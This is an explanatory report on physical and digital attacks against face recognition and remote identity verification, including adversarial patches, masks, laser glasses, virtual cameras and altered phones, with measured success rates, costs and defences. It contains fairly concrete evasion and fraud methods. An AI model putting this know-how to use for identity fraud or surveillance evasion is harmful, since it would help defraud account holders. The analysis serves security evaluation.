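The grey forehead patch from September 2025 looks like much stronger evidence of transfer. In dodging tests, ArcFace, the model that Kaznacheev and colleagues used to compute the patch, misidentified the ten wearers in roughly two thirds of video frames. FaceNet, which they had not used, did so in 92% to 99% of frames indoors and 96% to 99% outdoors.

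The patch worked better on the unknown model, FaceNet, than on the one it was designed for, probably because FaceNet is easier to confuse. The digital tests with a picture of somebody else's forehead suggested this, and FaceNet models also did worst in the face-paint trial. The physical trial didn't include the forehead picture, so it can't show how much of the 92% to 99% came from the computed pattern.

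The digital patch defeated a third model, SphereFace, 98.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the forehead picture and 29.4% for a plain grey rectangle. Computing the pattern clearly made the patch more effective against this model. But SphereFace is an older model, and the team did not test a commercial system or attempt impersonation.

The study is more persuasive about what makes a pattern transfer. The computer began with a blank rectangle and added soft grey blobs one at a time, keeping whichever candidate lowered ArcFace's score the most. It mirrored the left half of the patch onto the right. Digital dodging on FaceNet fell from 86.4% to 68.5% when the researchers dropped the symmetry, and to 58.2% when they allowed colour. Both changes gave the computer more freedom, but the patches also did worse on ArcFace. A smaller search may be easier to do well, and a simple pattern has less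 room for details that affect only one model.

Nearly all of the patch's effect came from the strip just above the eyebrows, and cutting off the top made little difference. Similarly, the hat stickers worked better the lower they sat.

### Hiding a face from the detector

A pattern can also attack the earlier step in which software finds the face. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a pair of black-and-white cheek patches, each about 5 by 6 cm.

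The method uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a detector's decision. It makes a map for each of three public detectors, combines them, and changes the patches until the combined map no longer concentrates on the face. The team photographed every wearer at several distances and angles and in different light, so each design was specific to its wearer. Each design took about 15 minutes to compute.

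Seventeen people took part. On detectors that the team had not used to compute the patches, the patches hid the face in up to 97.5% of pictures at a distance of 60 cm. At that distance, adding a second surrogate detector to the computation improved the success rate by 40%, and adding a third improved it by a further 12%.

The researchers also filmed demonstrations while the wearer moved and changed expression. Without patches, the detector found the face in all 647 frames. With them, it found the face in 3 of 575 frames (0.5%) at 30 cm, 11 of 645 (1.7%) at 60 cm and 19 of 352 (5.4%) at 90 cm. The team suggests that detection rose with distance because the camera captured the pattern less clearly. Surveillance cameras are usually much further away than 90 cm. Ten different random patches failed to hide anyone, so covering the cheeks was not enough.

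Ma and colleagues describe consistent results on commercial products, but they give examples rather than success rates. The patches hid faces from the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, from a photo editor, and from a surveillance camera that also measured temperature. The Chinese payment app Alipay detected no face when the wearer had on the computed patches, but with random patches it prompted the wearer to adjust the angle of the face.

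This kind of hiding is useful only against some systems. A street camera cannot match a passer-by to a watchlist if it never detects their face. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, point out that some gates open only when they detect a person who is not on a block list. A wearer whose face is hidden stays outside such a gate, while one who successfully dodges recognition gets in. A payment app also refuses the payment if it finds no face.

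Results against detectors can also go out of date. The same paper tested two more recent detectors on pictures from an older study of glasses fitted with infrared lights to prevent detection, and both found the faces. Ma and colleagues tested their patches on six newer detectors and measured large drops in confidence, though two showed some resistance in bright light.

### Masks and photographs at public terminals

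To impersonate an account holder, an attacker may not need an adversarial pattern that transfers to the target system, because a photograph or mask of that person already supplies the likeness. The obstacle is then the liveness check.

In 2019, the AI company Kneron tested masks and photos on face recognition terminals in public use. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*, a Fortune article (Roberts, 2019), reports that its team used high-quality three-dimensional masks to make purchases at Alipay and WeChat payment terminals in Asian shops. The team also fooled a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with a photo on a phone screen. The team said it had entered railway stations in China in the same way.

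A phone photo is among the simplest presentation attacks, and a terminal that accepts one has either no liveness check or a very weak one. Kneron's masks, by contrast, came from specialist makers in Japan. The company acknowledged that widespread fraud of this kind was unlikely, but thought someone might attempt it against a famous or wealthy victim.

Kneron was developing its own face recognition at the time, and its chief executive accused other companies of taking shortcuts. The airport and the two payment services did not respond to Fortune's questions. Fortune didn't report how many attempts failed, so the impersonation rate is unknown. Kneron did disclose that none of its attempts fooled Apple's iPhone X. The phone's depth check should stop a flat photo, but Fortune didn't explain why the masks failed.

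Ordinary screens don't produce a suitable infrared picture, so terminals and laptops with near-infrared cameras should also be hard to deceive with a screen. Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) built a screen that does produce one, for less than 400 dollars, and used it to show fake video to a widely used corporate face login. They limit their conclusion to infrared systems without advanced spoof detection. Like CyberArk's USB device, the screen casts doubt on infrared alone as a liveness check, but it is placed in front of the lens.

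### Printed photographs under coloured light

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) describes AdvColor, a method for getting an ordinary printed photograph past a liveness check. The attacker shines coloured light on the print, with the colours chosen to make the liveness model mistake it for a live face. The face recognition system must still be able to match the face under that light.

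In the laboratory, the lit photographs got past the liveness model 96% of the time and past both the liveness check and recognition 88% of the time. Against two commercial liveness models, the rates were only 10.6% and 3.2%.

Better commercial software is not the only possible explanation for the difference, because the attack also changed. In the commercial tests, the researchers used random colours instead of searching for the most effective ones. The commercial figures also cover only the liveness check, so the full impersonation rate could be lower still.

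Even a 10.6% success rate would be a problem for a service that allows many attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 67% chance of getting past that check at least once, or 28% for the other model. In practice, the attempts would resemble each other, so repeating a failed one might help less than this suggests. Limiting attempts is a simple defence in either case.

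Much of the academic work has tried to make adversarial patterns hard to see, but *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* suggests that industry might care more about how easy an attack is to carry out. An unattended terminal has no staff to notice a brightly lit photograph, and many more people can print a portrait than can compute an adversarial pattern. The argument is weaker for a staffed border gate, where an officer would see the print immediately.

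### Printed masks and projected light

Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe AT3D, a 2023 method in which the attacker computes a three-dimensional shape with an adversarial texture, prints it and wears it on the face. The shape has some of the depth that a flat print lacks. They report that AT3D evaded both recognition systems and spoof detection, but they give no separate rates for dodging and impersonation. They also warn that the method needs specialised printing and a precise fit.

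AT3D's search method is meant to help its design transfer to models the attacker has never seen. It changes the coefficients of a statistical model of human faces rather than adjusting every coloured point freely. These coefficients are a fairly short list of numbers that together determine a face's shape and surface, so the resulting design resembles parts of a plausible face. Recognition models all respond to facial features, but each responds differently to meaningless noise, so a design made of facial features is more likely to affect an unseen model.

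Wei and colleagues describe an earlier method for flat patches that used the same idea, confining the search to images that a face-generating network could produce. They call transfer to unknown commercial systems without trial queries a central challenge for wearable patterns. Like the symmetry and grey shades of the forehead patch, the restriction to plausible faces leaves the computer fewer ways to exploit a single surrogate.

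ProjAttacker (2025) projects the adversarial design onto the face instead of using a printed object, so the attacker can change the design without making a new mask. Borsukiewicz and colleagues object that this requires dedicated equipment and controlled lighting, which rules out most public places. They credit AT3D with defeating spoof detection but don't say the same of ProjAttacker. In principle, projected light has an advantage against spoof detection because the face underneath is alive and moving, though an active check that flashes its own colours might detect the extra light.

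According to Wei and colleagues, patterns designed without accounting for the camera lose much of their effect when captured under realistic conditions. Lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression all alter the picture before it reaches the recogniser. AT3D and ProjAttacker reduce this loss by including the capture process in the calculation.

### A laser in a pair of glasses

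Wang and colleagues at the University of Kansas used glasses containing a small infrared laser aimed at the camera. People can't see the light, but a camera sensor picks it up. The beam produces a pattern of rings in the lens that blurs part of the image and brightens the red channel. The wearer is a living person, so there is no paper or screen to detect.

A strong laser beam overexposes the picture so much that the software finds no face. At lower strengths, the software still finds a face but may fail to recognise it (dodging) or may match it to someone else (impersonation). The useful range is narrow and differs between people, and the same setting can cause dodging for one wearer and impersonation for another.

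The team first tested the laser without any guidance. For dodging, five wearers tried 190 settings in front of a system that used FaceNet. On average, only 18 settings worked, which the paper gives as 9.4%. This protects someone poorly if they must stay unrecognised the whole time, because the system may identify them while they search for a setting that works.

Unguided impersonation succeeded much less often. The researchers picked five targets at random, and 15 wearers tried all 190 settings against each, for 2,850 attempts per target. Two targets were never matched. The other three were matched 22, 17 and 6 times, or in 0.77%, 0.60% and 0.21% of attempts. (The paper prints 2.1% for the last of these, but 6 out of 2,850 is 0.21%.) Over all five targets, about one attempt in 317 succeeded. A full run through the settings took almost five minutes.

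Impersonating any enrolled user was far easier than impersonating a specific one. In physical tests with a database of 1,000 users and another model, DeepFace, each of the 15 wearers matched at least one user. That would be enough to open a door that admits any of 1,000 employees, but getting into a bank account requires matching its owner. The distance measure used to compare embeddings also made a large difference. In simulations with the same 15 people, the laser produced matches with 722 users under one measure and 181 under another.

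To improve on these results, the team simulated the laser's effect on photographs to look for promising settings before testing on the camera. For impersonation, they also used the simulation to help choose which of the available people should wear the glasses for a given target. The paper gives a success rate of 80% within eight seconds as an example of what this guidance can achieve, but that figure doesn't distinguish dodging from impersonation.

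The guided version assumes that the attacker knows the recognition model, the enrolled faces and the camera, although transfer was supposed to make this knowledge unnecessary. The team also reports that the laser worked on commercial models without it. In every case, the wearer must stand within about 20 to 60 cm of the camera and keep the beam pointed at it. People normally stand that close to a door terminal, which keeps taking pictures until it recognises someone, but the attack would not help a person walking past a camera on a lamp post.

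## What access each attack needs

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions the attack requires. The laser glasses don't work at a distance, and an altered phone helps an attacker only if the service accepts pictures from the customer's own phone.

### MITRE's definitions

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has an entry for attackers who can reach only the scene that a system observes. *Physical Environment Access*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND that reproduces the entry, describes influencing a model through "access to wherever the data is being collected". An attacker can change the data during collection to carry out modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. D3FEND's *AI Model Access* describes a range that runs from this kind of access to full knowledge of the model's internals.

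The definition covers anyone who walks past a street camera, as well as a fraudster who has far more control because they are holding the phone that takes the picture.

Physical countermeasures are objects an attacker makes or buys for an attack. MITRE divides them into those that disrupt the model, such as disguises, decoys and patterns on stickers or T-shirts, and those that disrupt the sensor, such as laser pointers and light bulbs.

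MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) covers owning the device in a separate entry, Consumer Hardware. It states that ownership gives the attacker "complete control of the environment" and that such devices can be hard to trace. The July 2026 version grades Consumer Hardware as "realized" and Physical Countermeasures only as "demonstrated". This fits the court cases, in which criminals used phones and face swaps but no adversarial patterns, though the grades cover attacks on every kind of AI.

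### The attacks side by side

*FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, sorts attacks by the kind of change to the picture, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and whether each change is made for one picture or works on many. Outside a laboratory, who owns the camera, who is watching and how often the attacker can try also matter. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the recognition system.

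| Attack | Who owns the camera | If staff are watching | Knowledge of the model | Tries | Photograph of the victim | How far one success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pattern | Usually the operator | Possible if the object looks ordinary, until someone asks the wearer to remove it | Full in most experiments; otherwise a substitute model or many scores | More tries help impersonation; dodging has to work every time | Only to impersonate | Often one wearer and one model, though one fabric mask hid 29 of 30 people |
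| Photograph or mask | Operator or attacker | A photograph fails; a good mask might pass | None | One may be enough if the liveness check is weak | Yes | Same victim, wherever the check is equally weak |
| Projected light | Usually the operator | Coloured light is obvious; an infrared laser is invisible | None for blind trials; model, enrolled faces and camera for the guided laser | Hundreds for blind laser impersonation | For lit photographs and guided impersonation | Laser settings differ between wearers |
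| Interference with the sensor | Operator | Hard to hide at a range of centimetres | None, but the camera's design matters | Not reported | No; the tests covered face detection only | Probably to cameras of the same design |
| Altered phone | Attacker | Usually nobody is; staff on a video call see only what the phone sends | None | As many as the server allows | Yes, or a video | Many victims, until the app changes |
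| Altered network link | Operator or attacker | Staff at the camera see nothing odd | None, but the message format matters | Few, once the server accepts a forged message | To replace a picture, but not to enrol a new face | Every app or door with the same flaw |

The worn pattern requires the most knowledge of the face recognition model, but even a model kept as a trade secret may be fairly easy to obtain. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a review of tools for avoiding face recognition, reports that many operators, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license a ready-trained model. Someone who licensed the same product could test patterns on it in private, though they would still have to guess the operator's match threshold.

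A guard beside the camera may not protect the network link, because the guard can watch the person at the door but not the data in transit. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* describes a common arrangement in which an on-site camera sends its pictures to a remote service for processing.

CyberArk's USB device doesn't fit neatly into any row because the victim owns the computer but the attacker supplies the camera. The attacker also needs an infrared picture of the victim.

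### How many tries

An attack that works only occasionally is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. In the 2016 eyeglass study, two of the impersonations matched their target in about one picture in six. Sharif and colleagues thought this might be enough for a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not for a system that limits them. At that rate, five independent tries, the number Face ID allows before it requires a passcode, would give about a 60% chance of at least one match. Real tries aren't independent and would help less. With the study's confidence thresholds applied, neither of those two pairs of glasses matched in any picture.

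An attacker can also learn from a system's answers. The same team tried this on Face++, a commercial recognition service, after training it to recognise ten people. For each picture, the service returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. The team's program drew 25 random pairs of glasses on a digital photograph of the attacker, then repeatedly shifted each pair's colours towards that pair's best version so far and the best version of any pair. If the target wasn't among the three names, the program first aimed at someone who was, in the hope that the target would then appear.

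All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. For one pair of people, the average was 25, the size of the opening batch, so random glasses were apparently enough.

Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, enough for more than 370 attacks even at the highest average number of queries per attack. This limit was meant to control ordinary use and did not prevent the attack, but a lockout after five failures probably would have. The program also used the scores Face++ returned to detect when it was getting closer, and a door that only opens or stays shut reveals much less. The researchers never printed these glasses, and a search among ten people is easier to mislead than one among thousands.

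Limits on failed attempts per account also do little against an attacker who can switch to another name. Persona, which sells identity checks, says in Biometric Update's *Persona's 2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) that some fraud rings use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks. An operator would need to count failures by device and internet connection as well as by account.

### When the attacker owns the phone

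Remote identity checks face a problem that better analysis of faces may never solve. The argument goes as follows:

1. The app runs on the attacker's phone.
2. The phone's owner can alter its software.
3. The server sees only what the phone sends.
4. Therefore, if fake images are good enough, the server can't tell them from real ones by their content alone.

The app runs on the attacker's phone whenever a bank lets new customers sign up from any device. For existing customers, the bank may already know the customer's usual phone and can treat a login from another one as suspicious. The bank could also require people to use a camera in a branch, which would keep the attacker's phone out of the check but give up most of the convenience of doing it remotely.

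There is good evidence that owners can alter the software. Zhang and colleagues used a modified version of Android to get past the tamper checks in all 12 apps they studied closely. In its report on iProov's exercise, SecurityBrief UK says a virtual camera removes some protections that rely on trust in the hardware. But ownership doesn't give complete control. Device attestation can provide hardware-signed evidence that the software is unaltered, and the owner can't produce that evidence just by changing the app.

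An attacker can respond by leaving the phone unaltered and pointing its camera at a screen that shows the fake. All the hardware evidence is then true, and the injection attack has become a presentation attack again. The bank is still better off, because PAD may detect the screen. But it loses this advantage if it also accepts phones that can't supply the evidence, since the attacker will use one of those.

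The server depends on the phone for pictures, but it has other information too. It can send a random instruction and time the answer with its own clock, which may expose the delay of a live face swap. However, response times also vary between networks, which can mask that delay. If genuine phones took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to answer, a face swap that added 0.1 seconds would often stay within that range. The bank can also look for links between applications. ABN AMRO found the other fraudulent accounts in the Amsterdam case after investigating a single mismatched selfie.

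The conclusion depends on what "good enough" means. Let *d* be the largest gap that any test of the content could achieve between the share of fakes it rejects and the share of genuine videos it rejects. Then, for every such test,

APCER + BPCER ≥ 1 − d

If the fakes are statistically identical to genuine videos, *d* is 0, and a check that rejects 1% of genuine users must accept at least 99% of fakes. If *d* is 0.9, the same check could accept as few as 9% of fakes, so the argument is much weaker for poor fakes than for perfect ones.

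Biometrics Institute (2026), which uses data from the identity company Entrust, states that injected media often look the same as a genuine capture and succeed because of how they enter the system. But software may measure differences that people can't see, and many of the face-swapping tools that the World Economic Forum reviewed were imperfect.

Attackers don't necessarily need a synthetic face, though. Persona found that attackers were nearly three times as likely to inject videos of real people as AI-generated selfies. A stolen recording contains no traces of AI, so the argument's conclusion already largely holds for it, unless the check includes an unpredictable challenge.

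### A bank, a border gate and a street

Most of the attacks in the table are possible against a bank's remote check, including photographs, masks, altered phones and altered links, because the customer supplies the camera, the room and the light. An attacker who already controls the phone has no reason to interfere with the sensor. An adversarial pattern adds little when the victim's own likeness is available.

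A video call with an employee doesn't necessarily stop an injection attack. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detectives lay out types of deepfakes and common attack points* warns that injected video can imitate a webcam in these calls too. The employee can ask for something unexpected but still has to judge the response from video supplied by the attacker's device.

Most fraudsters seem to choose simple methods. Persona (2026) analysed more than 27 million fraudulent selfies and found that the vast majority of attempts were relatively simple presentation attacks. Basic virtual cameras accounted for over 80% of the injection attacks. These counts, like other vendors', leave out undetected fraud. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, said that high-quality AI selfies and injection attacks tend to appear when the target is valuable.

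At a staffed border gate, the authority owns the camera and the network, and the check doesn't use the traveller's phone, so altering the phone doesn't help an attacker. An officer would notice a sheet of paper or a screen in front of a face. The self-boarding terminal at Schiphol accepted a photo on a phone, but an attentive employee beside it could have stopped the attempt.

A realistic mask, ordinary-looking glasses or an infrared laser might escape notice. Sharif and colleagues wanted their glasses to look natural partly so that a wearer could plausibly blame the software for any mistake. But an officer can ask the traveller to take the glasses off without having to prove intent. Dodging is also no use at a gate that opens only for a match, because a traveller who fails the check would presumably go to an officer.

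Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities photograph foreign travellers on entry and add the photos to a larger database for use as reference images. If an impersonator got through, their own photo could end up in the victim's record and make the next attempt easier.

Against a street camera with a watchlist, the attacker usually wants to avoid a match (dodging), so they don't need a victim's photograph. Nobody asks passers-by to look at the lens or remove their hats, but the wearer can't control the light or the distance and never learns whether the pattern worked. The laser glasses and the electromagnetic interference don't work at a street camera's distance.

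Repeated exposure helps an impersonator but hurts a dodger. An impersonator needs one success, while someone avoiding a watchlist needs every pass to succeed. If a disguise works with probability *q* at each camera and the cameras err independently, the chance of passing *n* of them unrecognised is

qⁿ

A disguise with a 90% chance of fooling any one camera would get its wearer past ten cameras only 35% of the time if the cameras' errors were independent. Cameras that run the same software would tend to make the same mistakes, which would improve the wearer's odds.

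Wenger and colleagues also note that tools for avoiding recognition generally assume a system that works at large scale and doesn't single out the user. They expect the tools to fail if someone targets the user, for example by hiring a private investigator. The assumption of an untargeted system is more realistic for a shopper who dislikes being tracked than for a fugitive the police are looking for.

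Whether a pattern works depends on its setting. The fabric mask from 2021 worked very well in a corridor, but at a border an officer would ask the traveller to take it off. At a bank, the wearer would fail the identity check because the mask would make them look less like everybody, including the account holder. A pattern designed for an ordinary camera may also fail on a near-infrared one, for which Cohen and Sharif had to adapt the method.

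### What the attacks cost

Sharif and colleagues paid about 22 cents to print each pair of frames. Weiss (2021) gives the price of the altered phone in the Shanghai case as 1,650 yuan, or about 250 dollars at the article's exchange rate. That was an online seller's asking price, so the gang may have paid a different amount. The infrared screen that Hu and colleagues built cost just under 400 dollars.

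The 22-cent figure does not include the printer, the computing time or, most importantly, access to the model's internals, which an attacker might be unable to buy at any price. The frames were also made for one wearer and one target, so a new target would require another calculation, which might fail.

The phone is reusable. At the Shanghai trade's prices of 25 to 300 yuan a job, the income from 6 to 66 jobs would have covered a phone at the advertised price, before other expenses. The average cost of a successful attack is roughly

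(F / n + v) / p

where F is the price of the equipment, n is the number of attempts it lasts for, v is the cost of each attempt and p is the chance of success. Suppose the phone lasts for 100 attempts, each requires a new portrait at 30 yuan, and half succeed. Each success then costs 93 yuan. If a better check cut the success rate to one in 20, the cost would rise to 930 yuan, three times the highest price in the Shanghai trade. That would ruin a business selling cheap account registrations, but it wouldn't deter someone who expected to empty a large bank account.

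## Experiments on detecting injected video

A defence against injected video has to stop attacks without turning away too many customers. Some of the defences Carta lists examine how the video reached the system, and others examine the video itself. Researchers have measured error rates for several, but there is much less evidence on those that rely on signatures from a phone's hardware.

### Asking the camera to change its settings

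A virtual camera can deliver a flawless picture and still respond differently from a physical camera when an application changes its settings. In a December 2025 study, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. Their web page requests a series of picture heights from 11 to 10,001 pixels and a series of frame rates from 1 to 200 frames per second. After each request, it records the reported setting, the actual setting and the response time.

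A physical camera usually takes time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual camera can change settings in software almost at once. Some virtual cameras also report a new setting when the picture hasn't changed. In one pair of sessions on the same operating system and browser, the page requested a height of 1,001 pixels. The physical camera delivered it but took about 77 times as long to respond as the virtual one, which stayed at 360 pixels. No single response is decisive, because the same physical camera answered two of its six requests almost as fast as the virtual camera did. The team therefore trained machine-learning models on all the responses together.

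The team left the camera's name out of the model, although it would have been a simpler clue. In 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions, the name didn't identify the software. Many attackers had replaced it with something like "front" or "back".

The data also included 30,000 genuine sessions. The team used 60% of all sessions for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. The models had an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

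Even with an AUC above 0.9, a service has to choose a threshold. The table applies the study's error rates to 100,000 sessions, assuming that 1,000 of them are attacks.

| APCER | BPCER | Attacks that pass | Genuine users rejected | Attacks as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 100 | about 14,450 | 5.9% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 10 | about 67,600 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 1 | about 90,800 | 1.1% |

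At the most lenient setting, the model stops 900 attacks but also rejects 14.6% of the 99,000 genuine users, so only about 6% of its rejections are attacks. At the strictest setting, attacks make up 1.1% of its rejections, barely more than if it rejected people at random.

These shares depend heavily on how common attacks are. In the study's own data, 8.6% of sessions were attacks, and 37% of the sessions rejected at the lenient setting would be attacks. The model would therefore be more useful to a bank under heavy attack than to one that sees few attacks.

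The two stricter settings are also hard to measure with this much data. The test portion contained about 560 attacks, so an APCER of 1% means five or six missed attacks, and 0.1% means about half of one. The 91.7% figure could have been very different if the model had scored one or two attacks differently. The team says training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but doesn't give the new figures.

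A detection model may wrongly reject people with unusual equipment more often than average. Only 9 of the 30,000 genuine sessions came from computers running Linux, compared with 225 of the attacks. A model trained on such data could learn to treat anything typical of Linux as a sign of an attack, and nine sessions are too few to measure how often it would reject a genuine Linux user. One of the virtual cameras in the data is an ordinary program for using a phone as a webcam, which an honest customer might well have installed.

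The researchers work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that sells identity checks. They suggest running the model at a lenient setting and leaving the attacks it misses to liveness checks and other layers. This makes sense because the model doesn't analyze the face. It could catch a perfect fake if the virtual camera was easy to detect, but a check of the images could be needed to catch a poor fake sent through a convincing virtual camera.

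The model covers only virtual cameras used with a browser. It isn't designed to catch an attacker who leaves the real camera running and overwrites its video afterwards, or one who hijacks a session by phishing. The authors concede that an attacker could also falsify the camera's responses, but think this would take more expertise and effort than it is worth. That may change once someone builds the expertise into a program others can use.

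### Looking for signs of synthesis

Software that examines the images looks for signs such as flicker, unnatural skin texture or a seam where the false face meets the real head. Developers train it on known fakes, so it may miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested modern detectors on more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and the worst did no better than chance. Ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance, which is a problem for remote checks because phones normally compress video before sending it.

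Some commercial software does much better. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compared commercial tools on political deepfakes. A detector from Incode, designed mainly for identity verification, classified 91.07% of the material correctly, with a false alarm rate of 2.56%. A bank can't assume the same results on live video from its customers, because the test material wasn't selfies.

A bank has one advantage over someone checking a political video, because it holds a registered picture of the person. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) proposes a detector that compares the video with this picture and tracks whether the person's apparent identity changes during the video.

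Even a perfect synthesis detector would let through a stolen recording of the real customer.

### Movements that strain a face swap

A random instruction can defeat a recording, but a live face swap can follow the instruction. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) used instructions to push the swap into positions where its faults would show.

Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36. In the other 72, a face swap gave them someone else's face, and the altered video reached the system through a virtual camera. Half of these attacks used a program with a pre-trained model of each target, and the other half used one that works from a few reference photos. Each volunteer held still for two seconds and then did five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye with a hand.

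The complete system accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). The 95% confidence intervals extend up to about 10% and 26%, and would be wider if they accounted for the same six people appearing repeatedly. The team also excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time, and did not record how many there were. A working service would presumably refuse those sessions, so the published rates may omit some blocked attacks and some rejected genuine users.

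To find out whether the movements helped, the researchers ran one image detector on both parts of each session. The detector had not been trained on either program. Its AUC was 0.878 on the two seconds of stillness and 0.988 when they averaged its scores over all the actions. Part of this gain may come from having more video to average. The comparison would have been fairer if the volunteers had also held still for as long as the actions took.

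The results for separate kinds of action support this suspicion, since none of them reached 0.988 alone. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Action | Swap from a trained model | Swap from reference photos |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

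Covering part of the face, which was meant to expose a fake, made the photo-based swap harder to detect than holding still did. This was the only one of eight comparisons whose 95% interval excluded zero, and one in eight could do that by chance. But the result is plausible, because the program was running with a feature that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face untouched, so a hand may no longer have disturbed the fake. The team didn't test the program with the feature off. An earlier study had found this kind of challenge effective against older software, so a service that chose its gestures based on that study may now be relying on one of the weaker ones.

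Attackers also took longer to complete the actions. The median time per action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with the photo-based swap and 4.0 with the trained model. All six volunteers were slower when attacking, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, which is too low to justify rejecting anyone, but it could add to other evidence. Timing was most informative when people covered part of their face, so that gesture might still be worth keeping for timing even though it has become weak for image analysis.

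The extra time includes generating the fake and passing it through the virtual camera. Firc and colleagues ran every session on one server, and they recommend that each service calibrate the timing on its own system.

Six actions at 3.1 seconds each add almost 20 seconds to a genuine customer's check, not counting the time spent holding each pose. Some customers can't turn their head or raise a hand to their face. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explores using readings from the phone's motion sensors while its owner takes the selfie, which requires no extra action. The paper used controlled stand-ins for attacks, and it states that this is not a complete evaluation against injection. An attacker who can replace the camera's picture might also be able to replace the motion readings.

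### Coloured light

Sudden changes in light can expose delays, as well as seams and mismatched shadows in a face swap. The World Economic Forum recommends this defence and others, such as watching for newly installed camera drivers, but gives no error rates for them.

*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) describes a related method for video calls. The screen displays a distinct pattern, and software checks for its reflection in the participant's eyes. A face swap that generates new eyes would have to reproduce the reflection at the right moment. The method predates the face swaps that Firc and colleagues tested. Measurements of how well coloured light detects swaps from 2025 or 2026 are still lacking.

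The results of such measurements are hard to predict. The screen also lights the attacker's own face, so some of the colour may carry over into the swapped face, but the software has to blend that changing light with a face it generated from pictures taken elsewhere. The method also has limits unrelated to deepfakes. A phone screen adds little light to a face in bright sunshine, and the WeChat researchers got past a coloured-light check by making its colours predictable.

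### What a second layer adds

The table uses the challenge study's error rates to estimate the results when a service combines challenges with the virtual-camera test. It again assumes 100,000 sessions, 1,000 of them attacks. It uses the camera test's lenient setting and treats the two checks' errors as independent.

| Arrangement | Attacks that pass | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera test alone | 100 | about 14,450 |
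| Challenges alone | 28 | about 11,000 |
| Everyone must pass both | 3 | about 23,800 |
| Challenges only for sessions that fail the camera test | 125 | about 1,600 |

Requiring everyone to pass both checks stops almost every attack but rejects nearly a quarter of genuine users. In the last arrangement, people who fail the camera test can still be accepted if they pass the challenges, and about 85,000 people never have to do the challenges. This arrangement rejects about 89% fewer genuine users than the camera test alone but allows 25 more successful attacks.

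The two studies involved different users and attacks, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Assuming that the two checks fail independently is also optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to disguise a virtual camera probably has a better face swap too. More attacks would then pass both checks than the table shows.

### Signed evidence from the phone

Device attestation addresses the weakness that the customer controls the phone. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes the steps. When an app starts, the phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys tied to that app and to the phone's hardware. The private key never leaves the protected hardware. The bank's server sends a challenge, and the phone returns a signed statement about its software. The server verifies the signature with the public key and a chain of certificates.

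On Android phones, Google signs the result. According to *I-HITL* (2026), one part of the result shows whether the device is a certified model with recent security patches, an unmodified system and a locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system). Another part shows whether the app matches the version on Google Play. If the server ties each request to a new challenge, an attacker can't reuse an old result.

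An altered phone like the one in the Shanghai case should fail the device part. It is unclear how often altered phones pass anyway, because recent large studies have mostly measured how many apps use attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that the Android apps it examined requested an attestation certificate for only 0.98% of their cryptographic keys. It also cites a January 2021 scan that found five of 112,886 apps using this feature. Most apps have no identity check to protect, so these figures are weak evidence about banking apps. *AttestLens*, by MacDonald and Herwig, is more relevant because the 125,421 Android packages it analysed included banking and government apps. But it also measures adoption, and an app that requests attestation may still ignore a failed result.

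*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* points out that current services measure software when the phone loads it but don't check it while it runs, so an attacker who changes the app's behaviour afterwards may keep a good verdict. Guardsquare (2026), which sells protection for mobile apps, reports that attackers also circulate leaked device keys until someone revokes them. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check for revocation, but a leaked key remains useful until it appears on the list of revoked keys.

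Stricter attestation also excludes people with old phones. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the strongest verdict now requires a security update from the past year, which reduces the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5%. Of 100,000 customers whose phones would have qualified before, roughly 14,500 no longer would. The virtual-camera test rejects about as many at its lenient setting, but someone rejected by that test might get through on a second try. A customer whose phone no longer receives updates will fail every time, and has to buy another phone or prove their identity some other way. This mainly affects people who keep their phones for a long time or buy cheap models with short support periods.

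### Signing the picture at the sensor

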